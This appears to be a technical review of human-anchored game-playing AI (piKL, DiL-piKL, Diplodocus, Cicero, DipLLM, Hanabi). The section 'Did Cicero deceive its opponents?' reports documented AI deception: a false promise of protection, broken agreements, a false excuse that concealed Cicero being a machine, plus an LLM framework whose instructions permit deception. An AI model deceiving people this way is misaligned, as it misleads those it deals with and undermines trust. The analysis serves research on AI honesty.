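The convergence proof depends on the two players' rewards cancelling when we add up the effects of their updates, which is a case of a more general condition called monotonicity. Sokota and colleagues note that two-player zero-sum games satisfy this condition, but games with many players or shared interests need not. In the coordination game, the rewards reinforce each other instead and can push the drivers away from the tipping point towards either convention. A heavy enough penalty can make up for this. When λ is above 0.5, the game has only one equilibrium, whatever the anchor, but such a heavy penalty may give up much of the reward that planning could gain.

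Diplomacy is zero-sum in one sense, because the seven players' scores always add up to 1 under the scoring rule that Bakhtin and colleagues use. But being zero-sum guarantees very little when a game has more than two players. We can turn the coordination game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a bystander who makes no choices and loses whatever the drivers earn. The drivers face the same decisions as before, so both conventions are still equilibria when λ is small. Similarly, two Diplomacy players who support each other's units can both gain at the expense of the other five.

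The bounds on regret and divergence still hold for seven players. If all seven use piKL-Hedge, the frequencies of their joint actions approach a coarse correlated equilibrium of the regularised game. The theorems do not determine which one, or whether the average policies form a Nash equilibrium.

The difference between two and seven players also appears in practice. Bakhtin and colleagues describe an earlier agent, DORA, which learned Diplomacy by self-play without human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it played very well only with copies of itself and poorly with other agents, including human-like ones. They also report that two equally well-trained agents can each look very weak among copies of the other, because their training runs settled on incompatible equilibria. A shared human anchor should make this less likely, but only experiments can show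 whether it does so in Diplomacy.

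## Modelling players with different penalty weights

piKL-Hedge gives each player one fixed penalty weight, λ. People differ, however, in how well they judge their moves and how closely they follow common habits. DiL-piKL, short for "distributional lambda piKL", replaces the fixed weight with a probability distribution over weights, written β. It also lets an agent assume a range of weights for other people while using a low weight for its own move.

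### Why one weight fits people badly

Under the piKL policy, the chance of a mistake falls roughly exponentially with the value it loses, at a rate set by λ. In the chess tests described earlier, the penalty that best predicted players' moves was lighter for strong players than for weak ones. Jacob and colleagues also found that search improved each Maia model's predictions more for players stronger than those in its training data. As people get better at chess, their moves seem to change much as piKL's do when λ is lowered.

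No single intermediate weight can reproduce the behaviour of a mixed population. Suppose a position offers one good move and one mistake, and the anchor gives the mistake a probability of 10%. Half the players have λ = 0.1 and half have λ = 0.01. The table shows how often the players make the mistake, depending on how much reward it loses.

| Loss | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | Half of each | Everyone at λ = 0.026 | Single λ that matches the mixture |
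|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.3% | 1.5% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.026 |
| 0.05 | 6.3% | 0.07% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 0.041 |
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 0.0005% | 2.0% | 0.24% | 0.058 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | less than 0.0001% | 0.74% | 0.005% | 0.074 |

A single weight of 0.026 gives the correct frequency for the smallest mistake but makes the largest about 140 times too rare. A weight of 0.074 gives the correct frequency for the largest mistake but predicts the smallest 7.8% of the time instead of 4.9%. The weight that matches a mistake's frequency moves towards 0.1 as the loss grows, because players with λ = 0.1 make almost all the serious mistakes.

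*Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality* (Golman, 2011) proves a general result of this kind for games with two actions and, in the terms used here, a uniform anchor. If we measure a player's rationality by 1/λ, fitting a single λ to a mixed population makes it look less rational than its average member. The bias disappears when the two actions are worth nearly the same and grows as their values move apart, so a λ fitted to one game may be wrong for another.

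### How DiL-piKL works

DiL-piKL adds one step to piKL-Hedge. At the start of each simulated round, every player draws a weight λ from their distribution β, then uses the piKL-Hedge policy for that weight. An action's payoff depends on what the other players did, not on the player's own λ, so the same average payoffs can be used for every weight. In the example, when the mistake loses 0.1, a player makes it in about 4% of the late rounds in which they drew λ = 0.1 and almost never when they drew λ = 0.01. The other players adapt to the overall rate of 2%.

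Bakhtin and colleagues offer two interpretations. One treats each value of λ as a type of player. Everyone knows how common each type is, but not which type any particular player belongs to. Redrawing λ in every round represents this uncertainty about the other players. The rounds all simulate the same turn, so the redraws do not mean that people keep changing type.

Game theorists call this a Bayesian game. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, had already defined an equilibrium in which each player has a private λ drawn from a commonly known distribution, though without a human anchor. Their experiments gave significant evidence that people differ in how strongly they respond to payoffs.

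In the other interpretation, mixing weights gives the model of behaviour a fatter tail, so serious mistakes are more likely than under a single exponential. This does not require different types of player, and could also describe one person who judges some positions well and others badly.

Cicero, a later Diplomacy agent that negotiates in ordinary language, allows for such differences between positions directly. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), it multiplies every λ by a factor that rises with the spread of possible outcomes. When the standard deviation of a player's estimated value doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, the weights roughly double. The developers had noticed informally that people seemed less sensitive to a given difference in value when the outcome was more uncertain.

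If players really have types, their past moves should be evidence of which type they are. In the example, a player who made the mistake that loses 0.1 would almost certainly have λ = 0.1. Bakhtin and colleagues do not use this evidence. Apart from the opening turn, their agent uses the same β for every player throughout the game.

### What the theorems become

In every round, the piKL-Hedge formula gives a policy for each type, including those the player did not draw. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that each type's policy has no regret under that type's own regularised utility. The bound is the earlier one for piKL-Hedge with that type's λ, and it does not depend on how many types there are or how often the player draws them. Because regret is measured against each type's own utility, a type with a heavy penalty may pass up a reward that a type with a light penalty would take, and still have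 no regret.

In two-player zero-sum games, the policies converge to a Bayes–Nash equilibrium of the regularised game. This is a set of policies, one for each type of each player, in which no type can raise its own regularised utility by deviating alone. Let Q*(a) be the expected reward of action a against the average policy of the opponent's types, weighted by how common they are. The equilibrium policy of type λ is then

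π*_λ(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q*(a)/λ).

Both the average policies and those of the latest round converge, but the published rate for the latest round needs a small correction. The proof bounds the divergence averaged over a player's types. To bound the divergence for one type, this average bound must be divided by that type's probability, a factor the paper omits. With four equally likely types, the bound becomes four times larger, but the policies still converge.

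The convergence theorem does not cover coordination games, but mixing types can help there too. In the earlier coordination game, with an anchor that keeps right 90% of the time, two drivers with λ = 0.1 could settle on keeping left. Drivers with λ = 1 mostly follow habit and keep right, which gives the others a reason to do the same. Once drivers with λ = 1 make up more than about a quarter of the population, keeping left is no longer an equilibrium. If they make up half, they keep right 96% of the time, and the drivers with λ = 0.1 do so more than 99.99% of the time.

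### One weight for the population, another for the agent

A realistic model of people includes their mistakes, which the agent has no reason to copy. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore separate the weights that players assume for one another, λ_pop, from the weight the agent uses for its real move, λ_agent. During the search, the agent's simulated player draws its weight from the distribution β, as the other players do. After the search, the agent uses the average payoffs to calculate a policy for a fixed, low λ_agent, and draws its move from that policy.

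Several familiar methods are special cases:

| λ_pop | λ_agent | Resulting method |
|---|---|---|
| Any value | Very large | Behaviour cloning |
| Very large | 0 | Best response to behaviour cloning |
| 0 | 0 | Unregularised equilibrium search |
| One moderate value | The same value | piKL |
| A range of values | Low | DiL-piKL, as used in Diplomacy |

With a very large λ_agent, the agent plays the anchor policy whatever it expects the others to do. If λ_agent is zero and λ_pop is very large, the others play exactly like the clone, and the agent looks for the best response to it. If both are zero, no player is tied to human behaviour, and the search may arrive at a convention that people do not use.

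In the driving example with equal numbers of the two types, an agent with no penalty on its own behaviour (λ_agent = 0) would always keep right, because keeping right earns more when most other drivers do the same.

Cicero also uses a smaller weight when choosing its own move than when predicting other players' moves. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that its conversations then strongly influence what it expects others to do, but it can still reject the move a person would most likely make in its place. Cicero chooses the action that maximises u(a) + λ log τ(a), where u(a) is the expected reward against the predicted policies. This is the most probable action under the piKL policy, so Cicero does not randomise at this step.

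### Why a best response to a clone can fail

The best response to a clone would also be the best way to play with people if the clone predicted them perfectly, but real clones make mistakes of their own. In the cooking game Overcooked, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* reports that cloned players sometimes got stuck repeating an action, such as walking into each other. An agent trained with such a partner may learn to work around a problem that it would rarely meet when playing with a person.

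In competitive play, the main danger is relying on blunders that people would avoid. A clone may give a move a probability of 10% because people often choose it in similar positions, and the clone doesn't calculate that the move loses badly in this one. Suppose the move would lose the opponent 0.2, and the agent can set a trap that gains 0.2 if the opponent makes that move and loses 0.01 otherwise. The trap gains 0.011 on average against the clone, but loses 0.008 against the mixed population in the table, which makes this mistake only 0.74% of the time. An agent trained to respond to the clone would keep setting the trap against people who rarely fall for it.

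The same errors distort the agent's estimates of how good a position is. Suppose a defence holds only if a player finds the right move on ten turns in a row. If the player has a 10% chance of error on each turn, the defence holds 35% of the time, but if the chance is 0.74%, it holds 93% of the time. Bakhtin and colleagues say their method therefore gives better estimates for positions that demand accurate play, such as the defensive lines that can force a stalemate in Diplomacy.

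Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, identify further problems in cooperative games. A clone is often weaker than the people it imitates, so an agent trained with it may not learn how to play with good partners. The agent may also discover unusual actions that the clone happens to respond well to but that may confuse a person. The clone's response to a new convention is more or less arbitrary, because it has no human data on how to respond.

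To fix this, they first build a better model of people. They generate games using several values of λ and train a policy on those games. The policy takes λ as an input, so it can imitate players of different strengths. They then train the agent to respond to this policy, with a small penalty for departing from the original clone. When two actions have nearly the same estimated value, the penalty favours the more human one, which is less likely to lead to situations the partner model was not trained on.

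Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called BRBot as an approximate best response to a clone. It generally scored lower than their DiL-piKL agents, although the games against people were too few to be conclusive. Three Diplomacy experts reviewed seven of its games each, without knowing which agent had played them. One thought it succeeded mostly when its neighbours made severe mistakes, and another noticed many nonsensical offers of support to other players. The third thought its tactics were solid and that it played better than an average human, but said it signalled friendship to everyone at once, which made the signals meaningless. These comments are consistent with overfitting to the clone, but a weak agent might make similar errors for other reasons.

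### Do the others know the agent's type?

Drawing the λ of the agent's simulated player from β in effect assumes that the other players don't know which λ the agent will really use. They prepare for a typical member of the population, and the agent responds to that with a low λ. If they knew its real λ, they could prepare for that instead.

Suppose the search predicts that a neighbour will attack province A 60% of the time and province B 40% of the time, and the agent can defend only one of them. If both provinces are worth the same, an agent with a very low λ will always defend A. This is the best choice if the prediction is accurate. But a neighbour who knew how the agent chose would always attack B, and against such a neighbour the agent would do better to randomise.

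In the Diplomacy experiments, the assumption depended on anonymity. Participants in the no-press tournament knew that every game included one AI agent, but not which player it was. Noam Brown, one of Cicero's developers, commented online on a video in which one person played against six known copies of Cicero. He said the agent was not designed for that setting. He added that if everyone knew which player was the bot, the commonly known distribution for that player should be the λ it actually uses, and the agent would then play "a much more mixed, less exploitable policy".

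Brown also pointed out that anonymity gives the agent a reputation it has not earned. Players who cannot tell the bot from a person have to consider that it might retaliate if they betray it. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* reports that some participants in the no-press experiments tried to identify the agent so that they could attack it, but often could not tell it apart from the other players.

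Even when players are anonymous, opponents in a long game could learn from an agent's moves that it is unusually strong or predictable, and the search does not account for this. It also assumes that all players agree on β. Rogers and colleagues studied players who underestimate others because they cannot imagine anyone much more skilled than themselves, and found significant evidence of such beliefs in some of their games. Two equally skilled players may therefore expect quite different opponents, which a single shared β cannot represent.

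## Diplomacy: the main test

No theorem guarantees that piKL-Hedge or DiL-piKL will play Diplomacy well with people, so the case for using them in the game depends on experiments. Agents built on these algorithms have played against other programs, people who could communicate only through their moves, and people who negotiated in ordinary language.

### The game

Each of the seven players controls a European power, such as France or Turkey, on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. A player who controls 18 centres wins. Each player starts with three or four centres and one unit, either an army or a fleet, for each centre. On every turn, players write an order for each of their units. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. Players can build more units when they gain centres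 and may have to disband some when they lose them.

All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province fails unless another unit supports it. A unit can support any player's attack or defence, which makes allies valuable even though only one player can win. In no-press games, players can propose alliances only through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit.

Many games end in a draw or at a time limit. A common scoring system then divides the square of each player's number of centres by the sum of the squares for all players. If the five surviving players hold 12, 10, 6, 4 and 2 centres, the leader scores 144/300, or 48%, and the runner-up scores 33%. The average score across all seven players is always one-seventh, or 14.3%.

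In the papers on Diplomacy, an action is a complete set of orders for one player's units. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with ten units has roughly 140 trillion possible actions.

### Planning one turn ahead

Jacob and colleagues built the agent piKL-HedgeBot by replacing regret matching with piKL-Hedge in the one-turn search of Gray and colleagues. The same imitation policy supplies both the anchor and up to 30 candidate actions for each player. The search stops at the next position, so later play affects the choice of action only through the value network.

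Jacob and colleagues measured how often each agent predicted the order a person gave to a unit, using 226 human games held out from training. They measured strength in 700 games per agent against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ = 0.1, piKL-HedgeBot predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it was less accurate than the imitation policy but beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy.

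A small penalty for departing from human behaviour can make an agent stronger, because it improves the search's predictions of the other players while giving up little reward. Without the penalty, the search models those players as ignoring human habits too, which is a poor description of six imitation policies.

Search made the imitation models more accurate at prediction in chess and Go, but in Diplomacy piKL-Hedge at best equalled the imitation policy, possibly because the Diplomacy search looks only one turn ahead. Agents trained by self-play without a penalty were far worse at predicting people. DORA, which learned without human games, predicted 29.1% of orders, and a related agent that started from human play predicted 37.8%.

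A further test drew the seven players in each game at random from a pool of eight agents. This rewards an agent for playing well with varied partners, some that imitate people and some that use search. piKL-HedgeBot with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for a similar agent that used regret matching and no penalty. Both figures have a standard error of 0.7 points, so chance could explain the difference. The imitation policy averaged 7.9%.

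### Putting the planner inside self-play

piKL-HedgeBot's value network learned from human games, so its estimates allow for all the mistakes that people tend to make later on. RL-DiL-piKL, the training method of Bakhtin and colleagues, improves these estimates through self-play while keeping every simulated player tied to human behaviour. It is a modified version of DORA's training method.

On each turn of a self-play game, DORA proposes candidate actions and uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium σ. Its value function then moves towards the result expected from that equilibrium:

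V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α[r + γ Σ σ(a)V(s_a)].

Here a is a combination of all seven players' actions, s_a is the position it leads to, r is the immediate reward, α sets the step size, and γ is the weight on future rewards. In practice, V is a neural network, and training reduces the squared difference between V(s) and the term in square brackets. A policy network learns to predict σ so it can propose better candidates later. Repeating this over many games gradually carries information about final results back to earlier positions.

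Bakhtin and colleagues changed four parts of the method:

- **Search.** DiL-piKL replaces regret matching. The human anchor and the distribution over λ stay fixed throughout training, so the pull towards human play does not fade.
- **Starting point.** The networks start from human imitation instead of random settings. The data came from about 46,000 online games, and the researchers used only the actions of players in the top half of the ratings.
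- **Choice of actions.** Each self-play action comes from the policy for a randomly chosen λ, and the policy network learns to predict such policies. It therefore proposes both typical human actions and stronger ones, and the value network learns about the positions that either kind produces.
- **Exploration.** DORA needed a separate procedure for discovering new actions. With the human anchor, the researchers found this unnecessary.

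The resulting agent, Diplodocus, had two versions trained with different penalty weights. Diplodocus-Low used weights of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High used 0.01 and 0.1. In real games, both versions modelled other players with weights from 0.0001 to 0.1 and chose their own actions with a weight of 0.0001. On the opening turn, both used heavier weights, which made their openings more varied and more like people's.

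The benefit came mainly from using DiL-piKL in both training and play. When Bakhtin and colleagues used it only in search, with networks trained on human games, it did little better than ordinary Hedge, but with networks trained by RL-DiL-piKL it did much better. The penalty also kept the policy close to human play. Diplodocus-High became much stronger during training and, unlike the agents trained without a penalty, remained good at predicting human orders.

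### The tournament with human players

Bakhtin and colleagues recruited 62 people, from beginners to experts, for 200 no-press games. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and each agent played 50 games. Players had five minutes per turn. To limit the length of the games, each had a 20% chance of ending at the start of every game year from 1909, rising to 40% from 1913.

The table combines the results with those from an earlier test against a pool of other programs. The ± figures are standard errors. The Elo ranking covers the 43 participants, human or artificial, who played at least five games, and adjusts for opponents' strength and the advantages of different starting powers.

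| Agent | Self-play training | Score among programs (%) | Score among people (%) | Elo rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | λ of 0.01 or 0.1 | 28 ± 1 | 27 ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | λ of 0.0001 or 0.1 | 29 ± 1 | 26 ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitation policy | 18 ± 1 | 23 ± 4 | 6 |
| DNVI-NPU | No penalty, but human start and human candidate actions | 20 ± 1 | – | – |
| DNVI | No penalty, but human start | 15 ± 1 | – | – |
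| DORA | No penalty, random start | 13 ± 1 | 13 ± 3 | 32 |

Both versions of Diplodocus scored well above the average of 14.3%. They had the two highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. A human player came second in the Elo ranking, with an average score of 25% over 13 games and a standard error of 6 points.

These margins are too wide to establish that Diplodocus was better than the best people, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. They are also too wide to clearly separate it from BRBot. Diplodocus-High led BRBot by 4 points, but the standard error of that difference is nearly 6. Its 14-point lead over DORA is much harder to attribute to chance.

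The test against other programs was precise enough to distinguish Diplodocus from BRBot, and it also indicates what the penalty contributed. DNVI started from human play but scored only slightly more than DORA. Taking the candidate actions from the human policy throughout training helped more, and the full method helped most. However, five of the eight agents in the pool used DiL-piKL, so they behaved much as Diplodocus expected other players to. This may have exaggerated its advantage.

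The outside contractor running the tournament also mistakenly ended too many of roughly the first 80 games between 1909 and 1911. The agents had trained for the announced rule for ending games, and the human players knew that rule, so it is unclear who gained. But players preparing for a longer game may have had less time to benefit from their plans.

The three experts who reviewed BRBot judged the other agents in the same way, from seven games each, and no two experts saw the same games. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and thought that Diplodocus-High made little effort to cooperate. Another called Diplodocus-Low "very weak" and praised Diplodocus-High's ability to cooperate. With so few games each, they may have disagreed because they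 saw different games, but the disagreement also makes their verdicts weak evidence about either version.

Some of the experts' criticisms fit an agent that plans each turn separately. One expert noticed that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn and sometimes abandoned one before it had brought any benefit. Another found that Diplodocus-High kept proposing the same alliance to a player who had already declined it.

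Diplodocus stayed close to human play but could still make surprising moves. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra recalls a game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. The agent moved into one of Austria's home centres early on, which players would often treat as an act of war, and finished in an extremely strong position. Zijlstra credits Diplodocus with raising the level of skill in no-press Diplomacy, though he is not a disinterested judge, since he was on the team that built Cicero.

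### Cicero: planning from conversations

In full Diplomacy, players negotiate privately in pairs before each turn. Cicero, which Meta presented in the journal *Science* in 2022, plays this version. It uses a language model to write messages and DiL-piKL to plan. Conversations change the anchor policies, and the resulting plans determine what the messages are about.

The anchor is an imitation policy that predicts a player's action from the board and the messages so far. Suppose a neighbour promises to retreat, and the anchor gives retreating a probability of 90% and attacking 10%. If attacking would earn the neighbour 0.05 more and λ is 0.03, the formula for the penalised policy lowers the probability of a retreat to 63%. If attacking would earn 0.1 more, the probability falls to 24%. Cicero therefore gives a promise less weight when the player would gain by breaking it, so it doesn't need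 a separate lie detector to predict moves.

According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, imitation alone was unreliable because the model could learn accidental associations between what players wrote and what they did. The planner corrected for this by checking whether the predicted actions made sense.

Conversations in Diplomacy are private, so if Cicero and an ally plan an attack, its prediction for the victim must not assume that the victim has read their messages. Cicero therefore predicts the actions of each of the other six players separately. For each one, it runs DiL-piKL for itself and that player, with anchors based only on the messages between them, while the remaining five follow a policy learned in self-play. It then samples 1,000 combinations of the predicted actions and reweights them to allow for agreements the others may have made in conversations it cannot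 see. Finally, it chooses its own best action, with a small penalty weight of 0.003.

Each message starts from an intent, which consists of planned actions for Cicero and the recipient. For the current turn, Cicero's part is the action it actually plans to take. The recipient's part is whichever of their likely actions would help Cicero most. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 human games, then writes a message that fits the intent. Cicero recalculates the intent whenever it sends or receives a message.

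One example shows how the parts work together. Cicero, playing France, offered to end a fight with England. In one version, England agreed and asked Cicero to withdraw its fleet. Cicero put the probability that England would retreat at 85%, and withdrew. In a second version, England replied with hostility. Cicero put the probability of an English attack at about 90%, and attacked first. In a third, England agreed on condition that Cicero also moved its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept the armies in place, because moving them would have left it too vulnerable.

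Cicero's value network also came from self-play with a human anchor. Simulating conversations would have taken too much computation, so the developers used a single anchor for the joint actions of all seven players. People who have agreed on a plan coordinate their moves, and a joint policy learned from their games captures this coordination without any messages.

Several filters checked the messages before Cicero sent them. One group of classifiers detected 83% of nonsensical messages in a small test. Another filter caught 65% of messages that contradicted the intent. A third blocked messages that would reduce Cicero's expected score, for example by warning a player of an attack. Even before filtering, experts judged 93% of messages consistent with the agent's plan, compared with 76% for a language model given neither the plan nor the board.

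Cicero played 40 games in an online league with 82 different people, who had five minutes to negotiate on each turn. It scored 25.8% on average, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league. The website told its users that it had taken part in AI research, but the developers did not tell the players they were facing an AI. No message during the games suggested that anyone had noticed.

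These results show how strong the whole system was against people, but not how much of that strength came from negotiation, because Cicero was also good at choosing moves.

### Did Cicero deceive its opponents?

Agreements in Diplomacy are not binding, and players often lie. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* describes agents that play a modified version of the game, in which they negotiate joint plans through a formal protocol with binding contracts. Cicero had to win trust without such contracts, and its developers wrote that they had made it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

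Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute this. They searched the transcripts and found several cases that they describe as deception:

- **A false promise of protection.** Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help if anyone invaded there, and told Germany when England believed this.
- **A broken agreement.** Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.
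- **A false excuse.** When a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been. It replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The disagreement depends partly on what deception means. Park and colleagues define it as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some goal other than the truth. An agent can meet that definition without having beliefs or intentions of its own, so the North Sea case counts as deception whatever happened inside the program. But they also call the case "premeditated", and argue that Cicero cannot simply have changed its mind, because it approached England only after agreeing the attack with Germany.

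Cicero's design offers another explanation. Its honesty mechanism ties a message to the actions Cicero plans for the current turn, and does not cover promises to help if something happens later or excuses for being away. The intents for future turns come from a model that imitates people, not from the planner. The language model can therefore make the kind of promise people often make, while the planner chooses actions without treating that promise as a commitment. This could produce the whole exchange with England without any part of the program planning to mislead anyone.

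Meta used a "truthful" subset of the data to train the model that labelled each message with an intent. Park and colleagues also write that Cicero was trained on this subset, but its language model was trained on the wider collection of human messages, which includes lies. The language model learned from the labels to write messages that fit a given plan, although the labels could not remove every habit of deceptive players.

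Even so, the evidence contradicts the strongest claim made for Cicero, that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Park and colleagues attribute these words to Mike Lewis, one of its developers. A system that recalculates its plan after every message can make an agreement and then break it as soon as another action looks better. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *we need to talk about cicero*, objects that the original paper mentioned no misbehaviour. The paper did acknowledge that Cicero sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plans, but it presented these as errors and did not discuss their effect on the people who received them.

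Diplomacy players accept that others may lie about their moves, so the broken agreements are less troubling than they would be elsewhere. The excuse about a girlfriend is different because it helped hide from the other players that they were dealing with a machine.

### Measuring honesty and persuasion

A few transcripts can show that deception occurred, but not how common it was. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, collected more systematic evidence from 24 games. Each had two to four human players, with copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. The human players knew that bots were taking part. They entered their planned moves before negotiating, and marked their own lies and any incoming messages they thought were lies.

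A copy of Cicero won 20 of the games, or 83%. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 59% of the games if all the players had been equally skilled. The result still suggests that Cicero was stronger than its opponents, but by less than the number of wins might imply.

To detect broken promises, the researchers trained a program to translate messages into game actions, then compared these with the sender's final orders. This method marked 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people as containing a broken promise, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to one another and 1.2% of their messages to Cicero. When checked, only about half of the promises it marked as broken really were. It also missed false promises of a general alliance, so it might well have missed the North Sea deception. Cicero seems to have broken specific promises less often than people did, but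 these results don't show how often it misled them in other ways.

People nevertheless distrusted Cicero, suspecting a lie in 14.4% of its messages, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. They also lied to Cicero more, marking about 5% of their messages to it as lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to people. Their suspicions were unreliable. In messages between people, they correctly identified only five lies.

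Cicero and human players differed more clearly in persuasion. The researchers counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient made the suggested move and had not already planned it. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts. Players' distrust of bots may explain part of this gap, since Cicero never negotiated with people who thought it was human.

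Wongkamjan and colleagues also report that people could reliably identify Cicero, but the result does little to show that Cicero's play or messages gave it away. By the end of a game, people's guesses had an average F-score of 0.81, where 1 would be perfect. The F-score combines the share of bots they found with the share of their accusations that were correct. About two-thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero, so if the score treats Cicero as the category to detect, someone who accused every opponent would also have scored about 0.8.

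Another experiment tested whether conversation helped Cicero win against copies of itself. In 180 games, three of the seven copies could send messages and the other four could not. The messages were written in ordinary language, restricted to game actions, or picked at random from old games. The best kind of communication gained only 0.2 supply centres more than random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 supply centres. Cicero's strength in these games came almost entirely from its choice of moves, although conversation might matter more against people, who do not all plan in the same way.

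### Language-model agents

More recent work uses language models to choose the moves as well. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran piKL-Hedge on positions from no-press Diplomacy games played by DipNet, an older imitation agent. They used DipNet as the anchor, with a penalty weight of 0.1. They then trained a general-purpose language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to reproduce the resulting policy, so that it could choose moves without search.

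A language model cannot easily choose among trillions of actions at once, so DipLLM chooses an order for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already given. If each order has the right probability, multiplying these probabilities gives exactly the piKL policy for the whole action. Against six copies of DipNet, DipLLM scored 29.4%, while a version trained to choose all the orders at once scored 0.8%. A version that chose one unit's order at a time but had no piKL training scored 9.9%.

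The formula that Xu and colleagues print for the target policy omits a division by the penalty weight. Taken literally, it would produce a policy that hardly distinguishes good actions from bad ones. Their example of an opening turn shows a target concentrated on two actions, so their program probably used the correct formula.

In games against a pool of earlier agents, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. Xu and colleagues estimate, from the computing hardware used for Cicero, that DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much training data. Neither agent searched during these games, and neither could negotiate, so the comparison leaves out much of what made Cicero strong against people. In a separate test against six copies of Cicero that did search, DipLLM won more than one-seventh of its games.

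DipLLM also played against general-purpose models that had no special training for Diplomacy. It scored 60.7%, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 16.3%, DeepSeek-R1 14.6% and GPT-4o 3.7%. This is good evidence that training on a planner's results helped more than those models' general reasoning ability. All three models date from early 2025 or before, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

Other researchers have returned to the full game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model negotiate and give orders. After each round of talks, the model writes a summary for its own later use, in which it rates every other player from enemy to ally, lists the moves it has promised and records whether it intends to keep each promise. Cicero tied its messages to the moves it planned to play, whereas the instructions here explicitly allow the model to deceive. The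 system also has no human anchor, apart from whatever the model has learned about people from text.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares how people and language models negotiate. It classifies messages by tactic, such as discussing a planned move or reassuring the recipient about their position. Such comparisons may help explain why Cicero is weak at persuasion, which its results alone could not.

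The best evidence of how well agents play with people still comes from the earlier systems. Diplodocus reached at least the level of expert players in no-press games, and Cicero was well above the average of its human opponents in the full game. Newer agents have beaten Cicero at choosing moves without search, but Xu and colleagues tested DipLLM only against other programs. A high score against programs does not show that people would find it a good ally, as DORA's success with copies of itself had already shown.

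## Hanabi: cooperating with human partners

In the card game Hanabi, the players form a single team with a shared score, whereas Diplomacy players compete with their allies. A Hanabi agent therefore gains nothing by surprising its partner, and its success depends on whether both players interpret each other's actions the same way. Researchers have used the KL penalty in Hanabi for both search and training, and have tested one of the resulting agents with people.

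### How the game depends on conventions

The deck has 50 cards in five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so players see their partner's cards but not their own. The team builds a stack of each colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point per card, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and the team regains a token by discarding a card or completing a colour. The team loses one of its three lives if a player plays a card that does not fit, and it scores zero if it loses all three.

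Because hints are scarce, experienced players give them extra meanings. A team might name a colour only when the partner can play the card at once, and a rank only when the partner should keep it. Swapping the two meanings would work equally well.

*The Convention Gap* measured how much people rely on such meanings. For 9,017 cards people played on the website hanab.live, it calculated the probability that each would fail, given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. The average was 31.4%, but only 5.3% of the cards failed. Players on this site publish their conventions, so they may depend on them more than casual players do.

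### Search with hidden cards

Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on about 236,000 games from the website Board Game Arena. They then added the KL penalty to SPARTA, a search method for cooperative games with hidden information. For each possible action, SPARTA samples hands the player might hold, simulates the rest of the game with both players following the imitation policy, and averages the final scores to get Q(a). The new version, piKL-SPARTA, uses these values in the formula for the penalised policy, with the imitation policy as the anchor.

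When the agent samples possible hands, it has to account for what the partner's actions imply. The original SPARTA assumes that the partner follows a known policy. It keeps a list of possible hands and removes any that would have led the partner to act differently. With a human partner, a single action that the imitation policy would never take can empty the list. Jacob and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict a player's cards from the game so far, using games that the imitation policy played with itself. The network can still produce possible hands after an unexpected action. If all of them contradict what the agent knows, it follows the imitation policy for that move.

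The table gives average scores over 4,000 games in which both players always chose their most probable action.

| λ | Human actions predicted (%) | Score, one player searching | Score, both searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.6 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| 10 | Slightly higher | 21.5 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 62.4 | 22.4 | 22.9 |
| 1 | 60.2 | 22.8 | 23.4 |
| 0.5 | 56.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| 0 | 25.3 | 22.8 | 20.0 |

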